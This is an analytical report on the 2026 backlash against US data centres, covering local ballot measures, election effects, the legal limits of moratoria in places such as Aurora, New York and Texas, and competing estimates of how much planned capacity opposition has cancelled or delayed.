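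*Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists two more votes due in December. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, is due to vote on a 180-day moratorium. On 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, is due to vote on a ban on data centres of 25 MW or more. The Mandan measure is a response to one developer's plan, which still needs city approval.

### How far the votes reflect public opinion

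A record of 46 out of 49 exaggerates how united the country is, because opponents usually have to collect signatures before a vote, and they do so where they already have a project to fight and a good chance of winning. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* also lists petitions that never led to a vote. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. Elsewhere, questions stayed off the ballot despite strong feeling. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that a tax deal was not open to a referendum.

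Comparing Ohio's local votes with a statewide poll gives a rough check on whether the places that voted were unusually hostile to data centers. The state's 11 full and partial bans passed with about 73% of the vote on average, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. In a statewide Ohio Northern University poll published in October, 57% supported legal restrictions and megawatt caps. Some of the difference comes from undecided people, who answer polls but don't mark a ballot. The rest is consistent with greater hostility in the places that voted, though a clear majority statewide still supported limits.

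The 41 November results also amount to fewer than 41 separate decisions. Ohio accounts for 21 of them, and all four rezonings were for one proposed $6 billion project in Wilmington. Nine of the measures, including all seven in Illinois, were nonbinding. State law often protects projects that are already approved, so even the binding measures mostly restrict future proposals.

The one exception in November is no better as evidence of support. Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected by 325 to 105 an amendment that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large developments of any kind. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the amendment would not have affected the data centre already under way there. The mayor, who opposed the amendment because of its cost to a small city, has objected to treating the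 result as a referendum on data centres.

### Did data centres decide larger races?

The most convincing case of voters punishing officials over a data centre is also one of the smallest. In April 2026, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all four council members seeking re-election after the council had approved a $6 billion data centre, as E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* reports. The project dominated local politics, whereas larger races involve many more issues. In Georgia's 2025 utility commission elections, Democrats campaigned successfully on data centres' demand for power, but household bills would have been an issue anyway because the commission sets rates.

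In November 2026, Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that all three winners' platforms took hard-line positions on data centres. In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned earlier in the year that the issue was a serious liability for Husted.

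Exit polls give this account some support. In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on such answers. But people can call an issue major without changing their vote over it, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted mainly for Republicans. Voters ranked the economy and corruption higher than data centres. In a pre-election poll in Wisconsin, respondents also ranked data centres below the cost of living and immigration, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

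Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) points out that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. This is weak evidence because on data centres the scorecard largely tracks party. Republicans in Congress average 3.64 out of 5 and Democrats 1.97, so any election that went badly for Republicans would have removed mostly boosters. A useful test would compare the losers with Republicans who held similar seats. Democrats also gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, which suggests a general swing that would have hurt Husted whatever he thought about data centres.

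Keith Durkin, who directs the institute behind the Ohio Northern poll, cautioned against a direct causal claim in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). He sees the issue as connected to household costs and taxes. His caution seems right, although it does not rule out an effect. Brown won by 4.9 points, so the race would have been decided by data centres if about one voter in 40 switched from Husted because of them, but nobody has shown that this happened.

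Politicians were already acting as if they could lose their jobs over the issue. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promised to make the state the centre of AI development, but in August he announced a halt to new data centre permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a halt "in name only", promised a real moratorium and won. Because both candidates supported a pause, we can't tell from the result whether voters would have punished a governor who defended data centres. The result matters more for AI compute than all the local measures together, because Texas accounts for roughly a quarter of the data centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030.

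## What can local and state governments legally stop?

Most of the legal powers that officials can use to stop a data centre apply only to projects still waiting for approval. *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the energy consultancy Rystad Energy, estimates that only 16% of the American capacity it expects to open in 2027–2030 still needs approval. Rystad expects 121 GW to open in those years, out of the 300 GW that companies have announced. Its forecast already discounts speculative projects, so the share that still needs approval is probably much higher among the full 300 GW.

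### The powers of cities and counties

A zoning code lists what owners may do with each piece of land. If the list for a site does not include data centres, the developer has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit, which local officials can refuse. If the list does include them, the council may never get a vote. In Denver, CoreSite built a 180,000-square-foot data centre across the street from a park. Denver7's *Denver Mayor Mike Johnston says data center ban is possible* reports that the zoning code did not require a city council review of the project.

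In May 2026, Denver's council passed a one-year moratorium, which halted two more buildings that CoreSite had planned for the same site. A moratorium usually stops new applications or permits while officials write permanent rules. Mayor Mike Johnston has said that Denver's rules could restrict data centres by size, impact or location, and he has not ruled out a ban.

A ban keeps out every new data centre, while a size cap, such as the 25 MW limits that Ohio towns approved in November, keeps out only the large ones. It can be hard to tell from published descriptions which one a place has adopted. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) describes an ordinance in Longmont, Colorado, that caps data centres' energy use at 5% of the regional grid's capacity, while Denver7 says Longmont has banned large data centres outright.

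Local governments that own a utility can also refuse water or sewer service, as Tucson did. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) describes a utility authority that suspended both services for data centres at the unanimous request of the towns that govern it. According to the paper, this probably does not avoid the legal limits on moratoria, because towns cannot give their utility a power they do not have themselves.

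### How many places have a pause or a ban?

Nearly 500 American cities, towns and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers by the end of September 2026, according to a database that the Denver television station Denver7 built for *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*. The measures last from 90 days to, in rare cases, five years. Some have already expired, so fewer are in force at any one time.

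Other counts are much smaller. The National League of Cities, an association of local governments, launched a tracker in August that listed 76 places, including some where the attempt had failed. Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026) reports that the tracker is not exhaustive, and it must miss many places. Nearly 40 local governments in Georgia had approved moratoria by August, and Denver7 found nearly 50 municipalities with bans in New Jersey, so those two states alone would exceed the League's total.

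The United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so 500 is little more than 1% of them. That share understates the obstacle to developers, because officials tend to act where someone has proposed a data centre or may soon propose one. On the other hand, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that most bans are in metropolitan areas, while developers are increasingly choosing rural ones. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one local pause. It also points out that a developer who has to deal with many sets of local rules loses time and money even where nobody refuses the project.

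### Where these measures are weak in court

Courts have decided few cases about data centre moratoria. Current disputes are mostly about whether the local government had the authority to impose a moratorium, how long it lasts, and how far along the developer's project was.

New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota have laws that expressly allow local moratoria. In other states, local governments have to rely on their general power to protect public health and safety, which some courts read more broadly than others. In Texas, a law that took effect in September 2025 regulates how cities may impose moratoria, and counties may not have the power to impose them. Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers* reports that state senator Paul Bettencourt, who sponsored the law, told Hood County officials that counties lack this power. His letter threatened legal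 action, and the commissioners then rejected the proposed moratorium 3 to 2, according to The Texas Tribune.

After hours of testimony against data centres, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause in May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) describes the decision as a rare rebuke in a growth-friendly state. A developer sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded the pause two weeks after passing it. A rural county can hardly risk a claim of that size, so the developer did not need to win in court.

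Eagan, Minnesota, suspended large electrical service, and a developer argues in a court case that only the state's utility commission may regulate electricity demand. If the court agrees, towns in Minnesota would find it harder to defend any size limit written in megawatts, and a limit on floor area or acreage would be safer.

Courts usually defer to a council that writes general rules, even when it has little evidence for them. A board ruling on a single developer's permit acts more like a court, and a judge can overturn a refusal based on speculation or on neighbours' complaints without supporting facts. A town is therefore more likely to win in court if it changes its zoning code before a developer applies than if it waits and rejects an application that meets the code.

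A moratorium is also more vulnerable to legal challenge the longer it lasts. Courts in many states accept one of up to about 12 months if officials use the time to write rules. A longer or open-ended moratorium starts to look like a ban, especially if officials never write the rules. Denver has said it will keep its pause until new rules are in place, even if that takes more than a year, so its legal risk will grow if the rules are late.

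A Legal 500 article written by lawyers says a permanent ban is "almost certainly" illegal because it excludes a lawful use of land. That seems too confident nationally. The article acknowledges that there is little case law and that the rules differ between states, and it is mainly a guide to challenging restrictions. No court has yet settled the question by ruling on a ban such as the one in Monterey Park, California. A size cap should be easier to defend than a ban because it still allows ordinary data centres. Developers can challenge either under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause if the town lets other industries use as much power or water.

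### Vested rights

A developer's strongest protection is a *vested right*, a right to finish a project under the rules that applied when the developer committed to it. States differ on when a developer gains this right. In some states, a developer who owns the land and holds a permit can claim compensation for lost property only after investing in physical work on the site.

Data centre developers spend heavily on land, engineering and utility agreements before construction starts. A moratorium at that stage can cost them a lot of money and leave them with a weak legal claim, so developers who expect one have good reason to file their applications and start work early.

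Owners of approved sites may gain from new restrictions. According to National Law Review, early market commentary suggests that data centres that already have approvals and power are becoming more valuable, because limits on new sites protect them from competition.

### Aurora, Colorado

Aurora, a large suburb of Denver, shows how much depends on when a project applies. The developer Vantage wanted to build a 500 MW data centre called Trident there, near a residential area. It would have been the largest announced in Colorado. OutFront Magazine (2026) reports that the city council rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October. On 23 November, the council unanimously passed a moratorium.

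Vantage had already withdrawn Trident when the council passed the moratorium, so the moratorium cannot have directly stopped the project. CBS Colorado's *Aurora passes partial data center moratorium* reports that news of the withdrawal reached the council near the start of the same meeting, and that city staff had not known of it. Months of protest and the prospect of a vote may have led Vantage to withdraw, but it could also have had commercial reasons.

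The moratorium covers much of the city, west and south of a line near Interstate 70 and Powhaton Road. It lasts until 30 September 2027 or until the city adopts new rules, whichever comes first. The council deliberately left the undeveloped land east of the line open to future data centres. The moratorium could be open to legal challenge because the council passed it by resolution, and many courts hold that a resolution cannot override permit rules set by ordinance.

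Days after the vote, residents learned that Microsoft wanted to build a data centre near the Trident site. According to city documents cited in CBS Colorado's *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers in the Colorado city*, Microsoft filed the application in October and revised it on 20 November, and the city started its formal review on 23 November, hours before the council voted. OutFront Magazine instead says the company applied hours before the moratorium took effect.

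Denver7's *Aurora neighbors rally against new Microsoft data center* reports that the moratorium does not apply to Microsoft because the company applied first. (Accounts of the project's size range from 385,000 to 1.5 million square feet.) Aurora can still hold a public hearing, and Mayor Mike Coffman hopes Microsoft will choose to go elsewhere. If the council had passed the August proposal, it would have been in force when Microsoft applied, though it might have covered different projects.

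### New York's order and New York's bill

States rarely decide how a particular piece of land is used, but they issue many of the environmental permits that a large site needs. On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul used this power in Executive Order 62, the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres.

The order requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to stop processing certain permit applications to build or expand data centres that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. It applies to applications that the department had not declared complete by the day of the order. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order does not exempt projects already under construction. Such a project has to wait if it still needs one of these permits and its application had not been declared complete.

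New York's order does not cover local permits, so towns can still approve zoning. But Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) notes that the order also holds up environmental reviews of individual projects, and a local board may be waiting for one of those reviews. The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's own Empire AI research consortium.

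The pause ends when the Department of Public Service completes a statewide study of data centres' effects on energy, water, air and noise. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gives a maximum length of one year, which would end the pause by July 2027. New York's grid operator had nearly 12 GW of requests in its queue in May 2026, and the order does not remove them.

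The order is separate from the Responsible Data Center Development Act, a bill that the state legislature passed on 4 June. The bill would also halt DEC permits for a year, but DLA Piper and National Law Review's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* describe several differences between the two.

| | Governor's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
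| Size of data centre | 50 MW or more | 20 MW or more |
| Projects under construction | Not exempt as such | Exempt |
| Applications complete before the start date | Exempt | Not exempt as such |
| Renewals of existing permits | No general exemption | Exempt |
| Study of data centres | Must be final before the pause ends | Due within 18 months, after the one-year pause |
| Lasting rules | Agencies are to consider them | Separate utility rates, public hearings, renewable energy targets |
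| Status | In force since 14 July 2026 | Awaiting the governor's signature in early November 2026 |

Either threshold covers the largest AI sites, so the bill's lasting rules would matter more. They would make large data centres pay for grid upgrades and for any rise in commodity prices that their demand causes. A large-load tariff leaves out that second kind of cost.

Governor Hochul may never sign New York's data center moratorium bill. In early November, the campaign group NY Renews was still asking her to sign it (*Gov Hochul*, 2026). She has issued her own order instead, and the law firm Hodgson Russ expects her to veto the bill by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). The bill would also fail if she did not sign it within 30 days of receiving it, according to Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center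 Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026).

Maine nearly acted before New York. In April 2026 its legislature passed a freeze on large data centres until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* reports that she objected because the bill did not exempt one project under development, and Reuters' *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) adds that she wanted to protect the jobs tied to it.

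The legislature failed to override the veto. Mills then signed a law that excludes data centres from state business tax incentives, and she set up a council to advise on long-term policy. A single project that already had funding was enough to defeat a statewide pause, and no court had to rule on vested rights. New York's legislature voted about six weeks later and did exempt projects under construction.

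### What has changed since the November elections?

New Mexico has moved the furthest towards a pause. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to halt new large data centres by executive order on her first day in office. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are drafting a moratorium that could last 18 months and a bill that would make data centres pay their own energy costs. A few Democrats want an outright ban.

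When four Democratic legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". Supporters now include Nathan Small, who chairs the House finance committee and was an early backer of Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus that had to give up its gas plants. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original four, worries that such late supporters will weaken the rules that follow the pause. The proposals apply to new projects, so Jupiter could probably continue.

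Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, chose to regulate data centres without imposing a moratorium. KNKX's *More regulation, end tax breaks* (2026) reports that on 30 November he backed a wide-ranging bill and promised to end the state's remaining tax breaks for data centres. Ending them could bring in more than $25 million a year. A coalition of over 100 organisations had asked for a pause, and some of its leaders said his plan "falls far short".

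Rystad Energy notes that most of the winning candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, and expects this to have more lasting effects than the pauses. From January, for example, Virginia will require collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a 1 GW site, that is up to $1.5 billion, or about 5% of the site's cost.

### What can a Texas governor do alone?

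Greg Abbott's halt in Texas had two parts, which relied on different agencies. On 3 August he wrote to the state's utility commission and ERCOT, the grid operator, ordering an audit of data centres that wanted to connect. Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026) quotes his instruction that any project which did not comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid". The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that ERCOT then suspended a new process for studying large users in batches.

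The second part followed in September, when the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres. This closed a gap in the grid pause, because about half of the capacity planned in Texas will generate at least some of its own power. The campaign group Public Citizen said the regulator had kept issuing permits during the pause, which the agency denied, according to The Texas Tribune.

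The regulator resumed its permit reviews on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost the election. The grid pause was still in place in early December. ERCOT's audit report was due by the 10th, and the utility commission was scheduled to meet on the 17th.

Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor of Texas on 19 January 2027, has promised to halt all new data centre approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* contrasts this promise with Greg Abbott's temporary measures. In July, her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) argued that a governor could already impose such a halt by emergency executive order.

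John Hall, head of the Houston Advanced Research Center, an environmental policy organisation, agrees that extending the moratorium is largely within the governor's authority (Texas Public Radio, *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers*, 2026). Abbott's actions support this view on state permits and grid connections. But Abbott appointed the commissioners who run the environmental regulator and the utility commission, so Hinojosa may not get the same cooperation from them.

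Hinojosa needs the legislature's support to keep her other promises, which are to end the industry's tax breaks and give communities a say over new sites. Democrats will control the Texas House and Republicans the Senate. Some kind of law still looks likely, because a majority of senators have signed on to a bill on data centres' cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that the bill would take effect on 1 September 2027. The utility commission also plans to ask for wider powers over the industry, which suggests it considers its current powers too narrow.

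Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects that are already approved, which greatly limits the effect of a pause. According to figures from the research firm Modo Energy, cited in Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers*, Texas has about 25 GW of data centres under construction and another 4.6 GW with permits. A further 90 GW consists of projects that developers have only announced or submitted for grid studies. A halt to new permits would not affect the nearly 30 GW under construction or permitted. It would put the other 90 GW on hold, though many of those projects would not have opened soon anyway.

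Rystad Energy therefore expects a pause lasting until September 2027 to delay only about 3 GW, and one lasting a year longer to delay more than 10 GW. Rystad estimates that developers could reduce the capacity delayed by the shorter pause to as little as 1.5 GW by applying for a stormwater permit before they need it and clearing the land before 19 January.

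## How much data centre capacity has opposition stopped?

Local opposition ended at least $260 billion of planned American data centres in the first nine months of 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Eleven days later, the research firm SemiAnalysis said that local moratoriums would probably delay only three projects, with a combined 2.3 GW. Both figures can be right because the first is the announced price of all proposals that opposition ended, however early, while the second covers only projects that moratoriums are expected to delay.

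### What the trackers count

Data Center Watch, a research project at the firm 10a Labs, uses the broadest definition, counting projects that local opposition "blocked or delayed". Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports at least 75 such projects in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion, but gives no separate totals for blocked and delayed projects. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

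Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news outlet Heatmap, counts only cancellations. Its staff search regulatory filings and local media, and survey public officials. In the first quarter of 2026 they found at least 20 projects cancelled after local pushback, which together would have drawn at least 3.5 GW. If Data Center Watch's 75 projects include all 20, nearly three quarters of the 75 were delayed, not cancelled. Heatmap Pro had earlier counted two cancellations for 2023, six for 2024 and 25 for 2025 (Gizmodo, 2026).

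Cancellations then sped up. Heatmap Pro attributes about $130 billion of its $260 billion to the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. But *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that a third tracker, Relae, found only 16 projects worth $64 billion in that quarter. Two campuses as expensive as OpenAI's $32 billion Abilene site would account for nearly all of the difference between the two estimates.

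The most carefully defined list comes from Carbon Direct, a firm that advises companies on carbon emissions. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, included a project only if it had at least 100 MW of announced load or an explicit AI purpose. Opposition also had to be the direct cause of a refusal, a political reversal or a stall, so the list excludes projects that failed over a grid connection. Between January 2024 and mid-May 2026, 46 projects in 20 states met these criteria, including 11 in Virginia. Their announced value was $137 billion to $172 billion, though the study's summary gives only the higher figure.

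Carbon Direct's study is not independent of the other trackers, because it took some of its cases from Data Center Watch. It also gives the same annual totals as Heatmap Pro: six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026. These totals add up to more than 50, so they must come from a wider count than the study's own list of 46.

| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value | Disclosed capacity |
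|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion | – |
| Data Center Watch | Q1 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | – |
| Data Center Watch | Q2 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | – |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Under $130 billion | 4.7 GW |
| Heatmap Pro | Q1 2026 | Cancelled | 20 | – | 3.5 GW |
| Heatmap Pro | Q1–Q3 2026 | Cancelled | – | $260 billion | – |
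| Relae | Q3 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | – |
| Carbon Direct | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled AI sites | 46 | $137–172 billion | 8.2 GW |

Gutierrez also looked at who lives within three miles of each site. The communities that stopped data centres resembled the country as a whole, though they were slightly whiter and had somewhat higher incomes. Poorer and mostly non-white communities were almost absent. The study has no comparison group of places where data centres went ahead, so it can't show whether those communities lose such fights or have fewer of them.

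Other firms give lower totals. STL Partners, a consultancy, puts disrupted investment at roughly $77 billion in the United States and $42 billion in Europe, according to The News' *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). Industrial Info (2026) lists 132 cancelled projects and 54 on hold among those due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. These total only $97.7 billion, even though the list does not seem to be limited to projects that faced opposition. They average about $0.5 billion each, compared with $4 billion for Relae's, so many are probably ordinary data centres.

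### Why the totals mislead

An announced value is what a developer says it will spend over several years if it finds customers, finance and power. Heatmap News compares its $260 billion figure with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies are expected to spend on AI and data centres in 2026. The comparison is misleading because most of the cancelled projects would have spent little or nothing in 2026. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros argue in the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) that nearly all the proposals opponents defeat have no equipment on order and no grid agreement.

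A few large projects can also make up most of a dollar total. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* (2025) reports 20 blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) puts the tracker's full-year total at 48 projects worth $156 billion. The second quarter therefore accounted for 42% of the year's projects but 63% of their value.

Some of these problems make the totals too low. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and early proposals, which are the most likely to fail, often don't. Only 15 of Carbon Direct's 46 projects disclosed their capacity. If the other 31 were as large on average, the full list would total about 25 GW instead of 8.2 GW, though developers of big campuses probably disclose their size more often. Heatmap Pro's figures also leave out some projects stalled by the state pauses in Texas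 and New York, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Adding delays to cancellations overstates how much capacity opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch includes a project that opens six months late in its total at full value, as if it had been cancelled. Even a project that is formally defeated may still be built. Fortune describes a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, where construction began weeks after residents voted against it.

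The trackers also count sites, while a company may need only one of the several it has proposed. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the largest developers hold land in multiple places as standard practice, and often withdraw before a vote and try a friendlier jurisdiction. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW campus and applies in three counties. If two refuse and the third agrees, a tracker will record 1 GW of cancellations, although the company gets all the capacity it wanted.

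Even when a project has clearly been abandoned, it can be hard to tell why. In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250 MW data centre. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the developer blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested and petitioned against the project. People compiling a tracker have to judge whether opposition ended it, as they do for any project that faced both zoning delays and local opposition.

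### What should the losses be compared with?

Heatmap Pro's figure of 3.5 GW stopped in the first quarter of 2026 is the best starting point because it excludes delays and doesn't depend on announced prices. It is a minimum, since some developers don't disclose capacity.

The investment bank Jefferies considers it credible that the United States will add 15 to 20 GW of data centre capacity a year in 2027 and 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts 38 GW for 2027. BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research service, estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), which draws on satellite images of more than a thousand sites, finds 58 GW under construction. Rystad Energy's figures for the project pipeline are larger, and requests to connect to the grid exceed 1,000 GW.

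| Comparison | Size | 3.5 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Most data centre demand the grid has connected in a year (BNEF) | 10 GW | 35% |
| Credible additions per year, 2027 and 2028 (Jefferies) | 15–20 GW | 18–23% |
| Forecast additions in 2027 (SemiAnalysis) | 38 GW | 9% |
| Capacity under construction (Cleanview) | 58 GW | 6% |
| Expected to open in 2027–2030 (Rystad Energy) | 121 GW | 3% |
| All announced projects (Rystad Energy) | 300 GW | 1% |
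| Large users' requests to connect to the grid (SemiAnalysis) | Over 1,000 GW | Under 0.4% |

The first three rows compare a quarter's losses with a year's additions, which makes the losses look small. If cancellations continued at the same pace for a full year, they would reach 14 GW. That is 70 to 93% of what Jefferies thinks the country can add in a year, but less than 5% of all announced projects. Depending on the comparison, the same count can suggest that opponents are cancelling almost as much capacity as developers build, or only a small share of what developers have announced.

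Both conclusions are unsound because most announced projects, including most of the cancelled ones, would never have opened. Dividing by 300 GW therefore makes the loss look too small, while comparing all the cancelled projects with capacity that does open makes it look too big.

A fairer estimate counts only the cancelled capacity that would probably have opened. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, consider about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026). Rystad's figures imply about 40% (121 of 300 GW). If 35% of the cancelled capacity would have opened, a year of cancellations at the pace of early 2026 would remove about 4.9 GW. That is 25 to 33% of Jefferies' figure for yearly additions, or 13% of SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027.

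This is the loss before other projects replace any of the cancelled ones, and there are many candidates. Rystad does not expect about 180 GW of announced capacity to open by 2030, and some of those projects could take over the customers of cancelled sites. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted another 84 new proposals of more than 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026. Fewer of these projects are usable replacements than the totals suggest, though, because a proposal without power or permits cannot replace one that was about to get them.

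The third quarter could make the loss considerably larger. Heatmap Pro's $130 billion represents roughly 5 to 13 GW, depending on what the announced prices include. Meta announced its 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana, at $10 billion, which can't include many chips, while Abilene costs about $27 billion per gigawatt with its chips. Developers started building 8.4 GW in the same quarter, according to Cleanview.

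With the same 35% discount, that quarter's cancellations would remove 1.7 to 4.6 GW, or 7 to 18 GW over a year at that pace. A loss of 18 GW would be serious even compared with SemiAnalysis's 38 GW. But using Relae's total would halve these numbers, and a single quarter with a few huge cancellations is a poor guide to a whole year.

Heatmap News also reports that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, and that roughly $1 trillion of investment now faces sustained opposition. These figures don't imply another $500 billion of losses, because the half seems to refer to the number of projects rather than their value. By value, the $260 billion already cancelled is only a fifth to a quarter of everything contested, depending on whether the $1 trillion includes it.

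### Did half of 2026's data centres slip?

Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated early in 2026 that 30 to 50% of the projects due to open that year would be late or cancelled. Sims (2026) reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that Sightline had found 140 projects with at least 16 GW due by the end of the year, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. Axios adds in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that up to 11 GW showed no signs of construction in February. Since a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, very little of that 11 GW could open by December.

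Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as growing community opposition, so its estimate did not measure the effect of opposition alone. Some news outlets turned it into a claim that half of all data centres had been cancelled. The delays had a precedent, as 26% of the capacity announced for 2025 had slipped.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline's count of construction was several times too low. Their satellite images showed that two of the hyperscalers (the few companies that build the largest data centres) had more than 5 GW under construction between them, excluding sites that other developers were building for them. Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its year-end forecast for hyperscalers' own sites by only about 1%, and its forecast for rented sites by less than 5%.

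Their other objection is that Sightline took announcements at face value, which can make a project look delayed when it was never going to open in 2026. They give the example of Data City, a planned 5 GW campus whose first 300 MW was due that year. Satellite images show no work there, and the developer's website has little on it beyond a contact button. Another developer, Cloudburst, planned only 50 MW for 2026 at its 1.2 GW site in Texas, but some public estimates list the full 1.2 GW for that year.

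The best guide so far to how much data centre capacity will open in the United States in 2026 is a July forecast by SynMax (2026), a data vendor that checks construction sites every week. SynMax expected 14 to 16 GW, while SemiAnalysis forecast 21 GW. About 2 GW of SemiAnalysis's total was on land that nobody had cleared, and several more gigawatts would have had to open faster than such projects usually do.

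If SynMax is right, Sightline's estimate, which implied that only 8 to 11 GW of its 16 GW would open on time, looks too pessimistic, and SemiAnalysis's forecast looks too high by a quarter to a third. That excess is close to the low end of the slippage Sightline predicted, although it is measured from a different list of projects. The small revisions to SemiAnalysis's forecast are weak evidence in its favour, since a forecast can stay the same and still be wrong.

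Cleanview's data support SemiAnalysis on how much capacity was under construction. Of the 58 GW under construction in November, at most 38 GW had started in the previous 12 months, so at least 20 GW was already under construction when Sightline's estimate came out. But Sightline's 5 GW covered only sites due in 2026, and none of this 20 GW had opened by November, so the data do not show how much of the capacity due in 2026 was on schedule.

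Even 14 GW would be a record, at least 57% more than opened in 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings that year, and Jefferies counted 8.9 GW.

All the firms in this dispute sell data on data centres, so each has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals' counts, though SemiAnalysis is the most open about its reasoning.

### How much of the delay comes from opposition?

Many delays have causes other than local opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in New Jersey where the cloud company Nebius was to have 100 MW by the end of 2025. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling equipment took longer than putting up the building, so only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. Other projects slip because of bad weather or redesigned chips.

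Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is cited as the main example of opposition delaying a serious project. But the developer partly caused the permit problems with its gas plants, and in March the state's land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. Nobody can say how many months of the delay came from opposition. Even the total delay is uncertain, because in June SemiAnalysis expected first power in 2029, but in September it expected full power by mid-2028.

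SemiAnalysis's project-by-project audit of more than 300 local moratoriums comes closest to isolating the effect of opposition. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that about 21 GW of data centres were planned in the areas with moratoriums, but only 2.3 GW was likely to be late. The delayed capacity would be 11% of what was planned in those areas and 6% of what SemiAnalysis expects to open nationwide in 2027. In most cases the moratorium did not cover the site, came after the developer had its permits, or would end before the developer needed them.

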